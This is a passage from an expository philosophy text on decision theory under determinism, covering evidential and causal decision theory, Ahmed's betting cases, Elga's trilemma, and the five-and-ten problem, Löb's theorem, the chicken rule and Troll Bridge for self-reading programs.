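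Coyne seems unfair to call List's view dualist, because List holds that there can be no psychological difference without a physical one. But Coyne's main objection raises a real difficulty. In the table, Ted's thirst and his interest in the game are the same in both rows, so neither explains why he gets up rather than stays. The explanation is some detail of his brain that he would not recognise as a reason. List insists that having options is different from behaving randomly, and that an agent also needs intentions that cause his acts. Even so, once Ted has judged that the beer is worth it, it is hard to see why he should want his state of mind to leave open what he does.

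List's alternatives also involve one of the two changes that a different act would require under determinism. A world in which Ted's brain is in state B2 obeys all our laws, so its past must have been slightly different from ours. Even if List is right that this makes staying possible for Ted, we still need to know which parts of the world to hold fixed when we ask what would follow from his staying.

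### Evidential and causal decision theory

Causal decision theory, which Joyce defends, ranks acts by what they would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, ranks them by the outcomes they are evidence for, even if they do nothing to bring those outcomes about. Let v(O) be the value of an outcome O, and let A □→ O mean "if I did A, O would result". In their simplest versions, both theories sum over the possible outcomes:

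- Evidential decision theory: value of A = Σ P(O | A) × v(O)
- Causal decision theory: value of A = Σ P(A □→ O) × v(O)

The standard example in which they conflict is Newcomb's problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes a version in which you see two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday, a predictor whom you consider 99 per cent reliable put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. According to the evidential theory:

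- taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So it recommends taking one box, while the causal theory recommends taking both. Let q be your probability that the million is there. Since your choice can't change what the predictor did yesterday, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Many philosophers find this argument convincing, because both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the opaque one alone.

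### Betting on the Past

*Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case in which the causal theory looks much worse. Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition P written on it, and he offers Suzie a choice between two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

He then tells Suzie that P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she takes Bet 2. Suzie is certain that determinism is true, and she believes that she is free to take either bet.

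If she takes Bet 1, the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Because she knows this in advance, the evidential theory values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, and recommends Bet 2.

The causal theory recommends Bet 1. Whatever Suzie does now, she can't affect the world of 10 million BC. On Lewis's account, the most similar worlds in which she takes either bet have the same distant past as ours, so P is true in all of them or false in all of them. If q is her probability for P, then

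- Bet 1 is worth 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1
- Bet 2 is worth q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 for every value of q. If Suzie is undecided and q is 1/2, Bet 1 seems to be worth $4.50, even though nobody who takes it can win. If she becomes certain that she will take Bet 1, q falls to 0. She then expects to lose $1, but the theory says she would lose $10 if she switched to Bet 2, even though everyone who takes Bet 2 wins.

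Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. A bookmaker could take $1 from a follower of the theory every time they played. Ahmed compares the theory's mistake to ignoring relevant information about a tennis match. Suppose an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Nadal, but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should bet on Nadal. In Ahmed's view, if Suzie followed the causal theory, she would similarly judge a bet by how it does in a range of nearby worlds, even though she already knows how it does in the actual one.

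Causal theorists might reply that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and that they already accept that people who take both boxes end up poorer. Ahmed answers that many reflective people think it right to take both boxes, whereas almost nobody thinks Suzie should take Bet 1. He also says that only a "space cadet" (Richard Jeffrey's term) could seriously believe in Newcomb's predictor, while many sensible people believe in both determinism and free choice.

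Nor does the problem require determinism. Suppose that the laws involve chance, and that some proposition Q about the distant past is 20 per cent likely if Suzie takes the first of two new bets and 80 per cent likely if she takes the second:

| | Q is true | Q is false | Value on the evidential theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $3 | loses $1 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $3 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 |

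The first bet pays more whether Q is true or false, so it is the right choice under the causal theory. People who take it lose money on average, but some of them win $3, which makes this case closer to the ordinary Newcomb problem. A causal theorist can therefore defend the first bet more easily than Bet 1.

### Would it help to hold the laws fixed?

The trouble seems to come from Lewis's small miracles, which keep the distant past the same whatever Suzie does. If we instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, P would have been false had she taken Bet 1 and true had she taken Bet 2, so the causal theory recommends Bet 2.

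Holding the laws fixed also helps with another case of Ahmed's, *Betting on the Laws*. Suppose you are confident that a certain deterministic theory L states the laws of nature. Someone asks you whether L is true, and you care only about answering correctly. Obviously you should say yes. But suppose L is true and you are going to say no. On Lewis's account, if you had said yes, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and your answer would have been wrong. And if L is true and you are going to say yes, you would also have been right if you had said no, because that too would have taken a miracle, making L false. So the causal theory never rates "yes" above "no", however strong your evidence for L.

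Kment shows that the same problem arises in another case even if we hold the laws fixed. Billy's proposition concerned the actual laws together with whatever past there might have been. Kment's proposition is instead that the actual past and the laws, whatever they might have been, together guarantee that Suzie takes Bet 2. The payoffs are the same as before, and Suzie is still certain to lose by taking Bet 1. But if we hold the laws fixed, the truth of Kment's proposition doesn't depend on what she does, so the causal theory again recommends Bet 1.

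Could some better way of supposing an act avoid all these cases? Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that there is no such method if we want to keep the usual advice about Newcomb's problem. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. Elga considers three claims:

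1. If you care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods, and raising your hand endorses D while lowering it denies D, you should raise it.
2. If you instead care a great deal about H being true, and slightly prefer to lower your hand, you should lower it, because you can't affect what happened in 1900.
3. The value of an option is the average value of what might happen on the supposition that you take it, and the right way of supposing an act does not depend on what you want.

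Each claim is attractive to a causal theorist, but they can't all be true. Let a be the probability of D on the supposition that you raise your hand. If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true, so H has probability at least a on that supposition. By the second claim, H must be at least as probable on the supposition that you lower your hand. Otherwise, raising your hand would be better if you cared enough about H. But if H is true and you lower your hand, D must be false. So on the supposition that you lower it, the probability that D is false is at least a. Denying D is therefore at least as likely to be correct as endorsing it, which contradicts the first claim.

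### What could a causal theorist give up?

Joyce gives up the idea that Suzie has a decision to make. In a 2016 review, quoted in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020), he says that whatever an agent in such a case does, she could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. He doesn't say this about all choices in a deterministic world. If you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, you can describe the possible states of the world as rain and no rain, and neither settles what you will do. Suzie can't do this, because her winnings depend on the facts that determine her act.

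Sandgren and Williamson object that it is odd for Suzie to lose her status as a decider just because she has money on those facts. They also describe a case in which we would certainly want to give advice. Each of three possible pasts determines what the agent does:

| | P (determines the second act) | Q (determines the first act) | R (determines the first act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 0 | −100 | 200 |
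| Second act | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain that Q is true, and Ian is practically certain that R is. Barbara should choose the second act and Ian the first, but on Joyce's view decision theory gives neither of them any guidance. This objection seems strong, because Barbara still has to do something whether or not philosophers call her situation a decision.

Sandgren and Williamson's own theory uses counterfactuals but excludes some of them. Before Suzie compares the bets, she sets aside every combination of act and past that she is certain would violate the laws of nature. This rules out taking Bet 1 if P is true and taking Bet 2 if P is false. The remaining outcomes are a loss of $1 for Bet 1 and a gain of $1 for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. Even if it is true that she would win $10 if P were true and she took Bet 1, acting on that would be wishful thinking. Sandgren and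 Williamson accept that Suzie may be able to act in a way that would require a broken law, as Lewis thought, but they deny that this gives her a reason to do so.

Sandgren and Williamson's theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so when the predictor expected you to take one need not violate any law you know of. But the theory needs a threshold for how sure you must be that an outcome is unlawful before you ignore it. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent sure that P determines what she does. If she must be completely certain, she ignores nothing and takes Bet 1, although she will almost surely lose. If 99 per cent is enough, it is hard to explain why 98.99 per cent is not. Sandgren and Williamson leave open where the threshold should be.

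Kment thinks that a decider should accept every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and ask which option is best given those facts. If those facts determine her act, only one option is consistent with them, so Kment thinks she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is the consistent one. On his view, Suzie should follow the evidential theory to the extent that she believes unaffected facts determine her act, and the causal theory to the extent that she believes they do not.

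This gives the right answer about Suzie, but it departs considerably from the causal theory. If Ted is certain of determinism, he would always have to follow the evidential theory, and so take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Kment accepts that his account conflicts with the usual causal theory in some Newcomb cases, and he rejects the principle that you should always prefer an option that does better whatever the facts you can't influence turn out to be.

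Others give up Elga's third claim. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren suggest using impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but you act differently. They also suggest that describing the problem cases differently might be enough. Elga mentions the idea that what we hold fixed could vary with the decision, so that you hold the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. McNamara defends a causal theory that takes context into account. Elga says the difficulty with this approach is stating a rule that also works for decisions that combine the two kinds of bet. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco answers Elga by treating the laws as predictors and using the kind of dependence on one's own choice that made the man in Damascus keep changing his mind.

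Elga does not choose between these replies. Anyone who gives one of them has to deal with a fact that Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). In a deterministic world, facts outside your causal control can entail facts within it, because the past and the laws are outside your causal control but together entail what you do, which is within it. Van Inwagen assumed in his argument that this can't happen with the kind of control that matters to freedom. Anyone who thinks that Ted controls whether he gets up has to reject that assumption, and then can't also hold fixed everything outside Ted's control when asking what would happen if he stayed.

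Suzie should take Bet 2, but this doesn't establish which theory is correct, because both the evidential theory and Sandgren and Williamson's recommend it. The two theories differ on Newcomb's problem, where the bets don't weaken the causal argument for taking both boxes. The bets do show that a determinist can't always decide by asking what would happen if a small miracle made her act differently. That method goes wrong when her payoff depends on the facts that determine her act and she knows how they are connected.

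Ted is not in this position, since he doesn't care about the microscopic state of the world in 1900 and, for all he knows, he might still stay. But a computer program that can read its own source code may be able to prove what it will do. Supposing that it does something else then means supposing that mathematics is different.

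## What goes wrong when a program reasons from its own source code?

Unlike the chess program, a program that can read its own source code is part of what it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant show the trouble this causes with an easy choice. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but a program can take the $5 even if it makes no mistakes in its reasoning.

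### The five-and-ten problem

The agent and its environment are both programs, and each can refer to the other's text. The environment, U (for "universe"), pays out whatever the agent, A, takes:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Here A() stands for the output of A. The easiest way for A to decide would be to replace "A()" in this code with 5, then with 10, and see what U returns each time. That is how the chess program treats its moves, and it gives the right answer here. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, accepts this, but wants an agent that can also use logic to recognise copies of itself. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates a choice by what follows if the agent's program makes it.)

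Newcomb's problem shows why an agent has to account for copies of itself. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev writes the problem as a program that runs the agent's program, A, twice, once for the predictor's forecast and once for the actual choice. An agent that replaces only the second A() will take both boxes and get $1,000. To get the $1 million, it has to treat "A() = 10" as a fact about a program and work out what else follows from it, including the forecast. Causal decision theorists think the agent should take both boxes anyway, but Slepnev wants it to get the million.

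If the agent uses probabilities, this fails immediately. An ideal probabilistic reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows, and what A returns follows from A's code. Suppose A returns 10. The agent then gives A() = 5 a probability of 0, so it has to divide zero by zero to calculate the value of taking the $5, as Ted did when he was certain that he would get up. Ted could avoid this by being less certain, but an ideal reasoner that knows its own code has to be certain what it will do. A less than ideal program can have the same problem if it works out what it will do before it acts.

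An agent that searches for proofs doesn't have to divide by anything. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works roughly like this:

```
A():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
    if the search finds one in which x is greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

The numbers x and y can be 0, 5 or 10, and the search stops after a fixed time. If that time is long enough, A always takes the $5. This is surprising because the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 10, so we would expect A to find no proof in which x is greater than y, and therefore to take the $10.

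### A valid proof that leads to the $5

The explanation depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. Let □P mean "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By the theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because the statement seems like a harmless expression of trust in PA, so we might expect PA to prove it for every sentence. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is one of Gödel's famous results.

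The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P". Suppose that PA proves □P → P. We can then reason inside PA as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Then PA also proves that it proves L, because checking a proof is a mechanical task.
3. L and the fact that PA proves L together imply P, so PA proves P.
4. Since □P → P, P is true.
5. We have now shown that if PA proves L, then P. But that is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
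6. The supposition in step 1 is therefore correct, and P follows.

To apply the theorem to the agent, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument is:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then A's search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10. A conditional whose first part is false counts as true in this kind of logic, so "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true.
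5. Both halves of P are true, so if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. PA can carry out steps 1 to 5 itself by examining the two programs, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and the agent doesn't come to believe anything false. It is true, in the weak sense of "if", that A gets nothing if it takes the $10, but only because A doesn't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The Idle Argument relied on the same weak sense of "if".

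The agent can't correct the error by thinking for longer, because a longer search lets it find the proof. Experience won't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what would happen if it did.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $5 the response to a proof and the $10 the default. Benson-Tilsen considers a fairer agent, which searches for a proof of what each act yields and then takes the act with the highest proven yield. The argument can still work against this agent, but only if the agent knows that its search will find a proof that taking the $10 yields 0, if one exists, before any proof that taking the $10 yields something else. If the argument worked without this knowledge, the same reasoning would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

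### Would a little uncertainty help?

An agent may know its own code perfectly and still be unsure that its hardware will run it correctly. If it always gives each action a nonzero probability, it never has to divide by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this is often not enough. First, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about that case. Second, even when uncertainty lets the agent compare its actions, the comparison may be bad.

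Suppose that a robot is confident that it always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which it thinks has a one in a million chance of happening. The left path is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 to a robot in good order, but a damaged robot would do all sorts of harm there, worth −100. The robot calculates:

- going left is worth 5
- going right is worth −100, because if it goes right, its circuits are damaged

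So the robot goes left every time, and its belief that only a damaged robot would go right remains correct. But an undamaged robot could go right and get 10. The one in a million chance makes the value of going right well defined, but that value reflects what the robot expects to happen if it goes right because it is damaged, not what would happen if it chose to go right.

A reader of *Decision Theory*, a 2018 online version of Demski and Garrabrant's text, suggested that the agent always leave an infinitesimal chance of taking the other bill, so that it never treats a proof about its own act as final. Garrabrant replied with a case where the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. The agent disregards proofs that it will take the $5, but not proofs that its twin will. Löb's theorem can produce such a proof about the twin, which leaves the agent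 with two conflicting accounts of what taking the $10 is worth. If it takes the $5 whenever its accounts conflict, both twins take the $5, making the proof's conclusion true. The reader answered that the infinitesimal chance would also prevent certainty about the twin. Even so, the example shows that a program can't avoid spurious proofs just by ignoring conclusions about itself, because the same conclusions can reappear as facts about its environment.

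### Changing the order of the search

Since the fairer agent goes wrong by finding the spurious proof first, we could have it look for short proofs first. This works in the simple five-and-ten problem. The proof from U's code that taking the $10 yields 10 is only a line or two long, so the agent finds it before any proof that uses Löb's theorem.

But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the environment gets more complicated. Suppose we replace U with a program that provably pays the same amounts but does a very long calculation first. A genuine proof now has to deal with the calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it, because it depends only on the agent's not taking the $10. Slepnev adds that he could lead the agent into the same trap by choosing axioms that made some proofs longer than others. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012)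 describes an agent that checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious source can make this agent choose badly by giving it a valid but spurious proof.

### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov suggested a different repair, which Slepnev published in 2011. Before the agent compares any options, it follows this rule:

If there is a proof that I will not do a certain act, do that act immediately.

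Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. With this rule, the agent responds to proofs as Ismael's contrary device responds to predictions. If the formal system is sound, so that it proves only truths, it can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, because the agent would take the $10 as soon as it found the proof.

The chicken rule also removes spurious proofs about what each act yields. PA can prove from the code of U alone that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. Suppose it also proved that if A() = 10, then U() = 0. Since U can't return both numbers, PA could prove that A does not return 10. The chicken rule would then make A return 10, so PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the only result it can prove for taking the $10 is 10. The agent compares 10 with 5 and takes the $10.

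Slepnev's agent uses a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given sentence has a proof. No computer could contain one, by Turing's argument, but Slepnev was trying to define the best act, not to write a practical program. The agent is still deterministic, and a stronger formal system could prove what it will do, but the rule ensures that the agent's own system can't. This gives the agent something like Pereboom's epistemic openness and enforces Levi's weak thesis, since no option is ruled out while the agent is choosing.

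Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with the rule, because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is harder to apply to probabilities, because an agent that immediately does any act it gives a probability of 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal. Garrabrant mentions that a program with a haphazard method of finding proofs might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5", which would not trigger the rule but could still complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

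But Benson-Tilsen also proves that, for one class of agents, there is no alternative. These agents have a halting oracle and know their own search order. For each act, they test the possible results one at a time and record the first one they can prove. Suppose such an agent tests 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10. A proof that it won't take the $10 would let it prove any result for the $10, so it would record the 0 it tests first and take the $5. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore takes the $5.

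Suppose that, for every act, the agent first tests a result better than any it could get. If it could prove that it won't do some act, it would record this result for that act and then have to do the act. A sound system therefore can't contain such a proof, so testing this result first has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen shows that starting with the best possible result, or something even better, is the only search order that guarantees the best act in every environment of the kind considered. He describes this as small evidence that agents which know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

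### Learning by trying both

An agent that makes the same choice many times could instead find out what the $10 yields by sometimes taking it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each act at random with a small probability, epsilon, and learns from the results. The robot on the left path would eventually go right with its circuits intact and discover that that path is worth 10.

Exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and conclude nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This is like the chicken rule, except that it applies when the agent is too sure of its action instead of when it can prove it. Exploration can also be dangerous, since an agent that tries everything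 will sometimes try something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

Even safe exploration can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read your source code. She wants someone who wouldn't steal even if he thought he could get away with it. If you steal only as a rare random experiment, she may not foresee it, or may not think a single anomaly deserves punishment. You get the job and keep what you took, so stealing looks like a good policy. But if you adopted that policy, she would foresee the theft and wouldn't hire you. Exploration shows what happens when you do something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when you do it because you judged it best.

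### The troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic. The agent can instead wade through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than an explosion. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

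| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| The agent wades | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes whichever act it can prove has the higher value. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can then reason inside PA as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C and that the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
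3. PA therefore proves two different results for an act that the agent really performs, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves C, then C is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent also proves that wading yields 0, so it wades. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the bridge was safe.

The decision itself is understandable, since this agent acts only on proofs and, by Gödel's theorem, can't prove that its own logic is consistent. But besides failing to prove that the bridge is safe, the agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

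The agent also decides wrongly in a second version, which uses probabilities. It assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove and takes the act with the higher expected value, except that it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. This exception is a form of the chicken rule. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the exception. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has the lower expected value, so the agent could cross only because of the exception, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields −10, and it refuses to cross.

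If the agent put the chance that it would cross for a dumb reason at one in a million, the ordinary calculation would make crossing worth 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10, or 9.99998. But it never does this calculation, because it has proved that crossing would certainly lead to the worst result. It would still refuse to cross if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

Random exploration doesn't help, since crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, and the troll can punish it. Demski says that one kind of learning agent might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that learns only from rewards and never reasons about proofs. Such an agent may still avoid the bridge if the troll punishes its experiments, but if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses.

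One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent's reasoning sounds sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski agrees that this is not obviously mistaken, but compares it to rejecting a chess move on the grounds that you would have to be insane to make it and so would play badly afterwards. You have no reason to think the move is insane until you have looked at what it leads to.

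This seems right, and the cosmic-ray robot makes the same mistake. Both agents treat their own act as evidence that something is wrong with them, as evidential decision theory allows. But the mistake is harder to fix in Troll Bridge because the troll exploits the chicken rule, which was supposed to prevent this kind of reasoning. Demski calls this a catch-22, since dropping the rule brings back the more common spurious proofs and keeping it lets a troll take advantage of it. He adds that such trolls are not among his main practical concerns. The example is meant to test theories of what would follow from an act, and it may be too hard a test.

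### Supposing that a program does what it doesn't do

These repairs are mostly attempts to keep the agent from knowing what it will do. We could instead let the agent know that it will take the $5 and have it ask what would happen if it took the $10. That question is a logical counterfactual because it supposes something provably false, since the program's output follows from its code just as 12 follows from 7 + 5.

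Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles. Lewis's theory can't distinguish between them, because there is no possible world in which this program returns 10. On the orthodox view, every counterpossible is true, including both "if A returned 10, U would return 10" and "if A returned 10, U would return 0". Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against this view with examples about what computers can calculate. No program can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid, and none can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If some program could decide validity, some program could also decide halting, but it is false that some program could then also decide every truth of arithmetic. So some counterpossibles are informative. However, Jenny's examples come from a part of mathematics with an established theory of which problems would help solve which others,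 and there is no such theory for the consequences of A() = 10.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss one way to build such a theory. Causal decision theory can use a diagram of causes and effects, in which we cut the agent's act off from its causes and set it to whatever we want to suppose. A logical version would set the output of the agent's algorithm instead, so that every copy changes with it. Soares and Fallenstein test the idea on a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs:

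| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| This program defects | 3 | 1 |

If the other program cooperates with fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the causal theory recommends defecting. But if we change the output of the algorithm that both programs run, they either both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each, so the logical version recommends cooperating.

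The hard part is drawing the diagram. The agent has to recognise copies of its own algorithm, even if they are written in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled. It also has to know how far a change in its output should spread. A program that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time clearly depends on the agent's output, but it is less clear how to treat one that acts on a rough model of the agent.

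Searching for proofs requires no diagram, since a proof about the environment automatically accounts for any copies. But this method can fail when it evaluates a program other than the one doing the search. Suppose another program always chooses Low, which yields 1, though Medium would yield 2 and High would yield 3. We can prove that it doesn't choose Medium, so we can also prove, in the weak sense of "if", that it gets 3 if it chooses Medium. A search that tests Medium before High would then recommend Medium.

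Garrabrant conjectured that proof length could separate real consequences of an act from spurious ones. If one result is much easier to prove than another, it is the one that would really happen. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two acts. The first yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second always yields 5. The agent does the first only if PA proves that it yields 10. PA can prove that if the agent does the first act, it yields 0, and can't prove that it yields anything else. This is because the agent would do it only after finding a proof that it yields 10, which would amount to PA's proving its own consistency. So the conjecture implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent did the first act, though intuitively the agent would get 10.

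The counterexample also shows that the reasoning goes wrong by backtracking. The proof starts from the act, which leads to the conclusion that the agent's search must have succeeded, and then to whatever else must be true if it did. Lewis's small miracles rule out backtracking for physical events, but nobody has an equally clear way to rule it out in logic, where it is much harder to say which facts come before others.

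### Different code, or no fact at all?

Jessica Taylor thinks we should stop looking for logical counterfactuals. *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) begins with a robot that learns its source code, believes it can do X or Y, and does X. Later it runs the code and finds that the code was always going to produce X. If the robot still wants to say it could have done Y, it seems to need a world where the same code gives a different answer. Taylor offers two ways to avoid this.

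On the view that Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. While the robot was choosing, it didn't yet know what it would do, so it could compare conditionals about both acts. Once it knows, those conditionals are all trivially true and therefore useless. This view fits the idea that options are open only from the chooser's point of view. But it makes judging that another agent chose badly hard, because an observer who has already worked out the choice has nothing to compare it with. The view also doesn't solve the problem of spurious proofs, since a robot can still become sure of its act too early.

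Taylor prefers the other view, that if the robot had done Y, its source code would have been different. Its programmers would have written code B instead of A, and the robot would have found that its code was B. This world is consistent, so supposing that the robot did Y doesn't require mathematics to be different. Taylor's proposal resembles the theories that hold the laws of nature fixed and let the past vary, except that it holds logic fixed instead. (*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* defends a similar idea, that in Newcomb's problem we should imagine an agent with a different past self.) Taylor's proposal also blocks the spurious proof, because a proof about what code A does doesn't apply to a world in which the robot's code is B.

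A commenter objects that a world with different code may differ in other ways too. For example, a robot may have faced the five-and-ten problem many times and always got 10 by going left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider a world in which its programmers built something that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps programmers would build such a thing only where going right usually pays 100. The robot would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program designed to get the most money goes right when going left pays more. Taylor may be right, but the objection still seems serious. The robot needs to predict what is down the right-hand path in its own world, and the most plausible explanation of why someone would take that path may describe a different world. Taylor accepts that the theory is not yet worked out and that, depending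 on the details, Troll Bridge might still be a problem for it.

The same commenter prefers to keep conditional probabilities without defining them by division. Alan Hájek has argued that the probability of a result given an act is a basic quantity, which can have a value even when the act has probability 0. An agent could then be certain of taking the $5 and still believe that taking the $10 would yield 10. The commenter claims that this approach can avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. It lets the agent have sensible beliefs about acts it won't perform, but doesn't explain how the agent should form them.

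Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory requires reasoning about impossibilities less often than it seems. The theory has you ask what would happen if your decision algorithm recommended a certain act. If "your algorithm" means the particular function you actually use, you may be asking about something impossible. But it can also mean whatever algorithm you happen to have, and you might have had a different one. Someone who doesn't know which algorithm she uses needs only this second reading, which supposes nothing impossible. Hardly any people know their algorithm, but a program might know its own, so the problem may still arise for it.

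Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for such programs, but that the best solution is still an open question. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory, and others extend causal diagrams to mathematical facts. Kocurek suggests that supposing an impossibility means reinterpreting the words we use to state it, so that "A returns 10" stands for something that could be true. We would then find out what follows by considering other interpretations, but there are a great many, and Kocurek does not claim to have a complete theory of which ones to consider.

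The firmest results so far are negative. Certain simple agents take the $5 because of Löb's theorem, the chicken rule is the only safe search order for the agents that Benson-Tilsen describes, and the proof-length conjecture has a counterexample. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether a satisfactory general method for counterpossibles exists, or even whether some questions about them are meaningful. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that no counterfactual is correct independently of the agent's own model, and that we think otherwise only because we look at decision problems from outside.

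They reply that this would still leave the puzzle of how intelligent agents manage to choose well. That seems right. Even if counterfactuals are only tools an agent invents, some lead it to the $10 and others to the $5. We can judge the tools by their results without believing in facts about impossible worlds, though the agent can't judge them this way from inside the problem.

### Why do people take the $10?

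People have no trouble with this choice, even though they often know which bill they will take. This may be partly because they don't know their own algorithm, so they can't use it to prove what they will do. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the cosmic-ray robot goes wrong without any proof, just by being confident about its habits.

Demski suggests that people usually don't think about themselves when they imagine their options. Someone who imagines taking the $5 thinks about having five dollars in her hand, not about what would have made her take it. She treats the choice as Alexei treats his game, which works well enough for choosing between two bills. If she does think about herself, her predictions can become as absurd as the program's. She may conclude that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. This is harmless because she was right to reject the $5 and still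 takes the $10, whereas the program's absurd prediction is about the $10, the bill it should take. It seems hard for a person to make the program's mistake, perhaps because she compares the bills before she wonders what sort of person would take the smaller one. Nobody has yet turned this order of reasoning into a rule that also works when the environment contains copies of the agent.

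## Can an agent hold accurate and consistent beliefs about itself?

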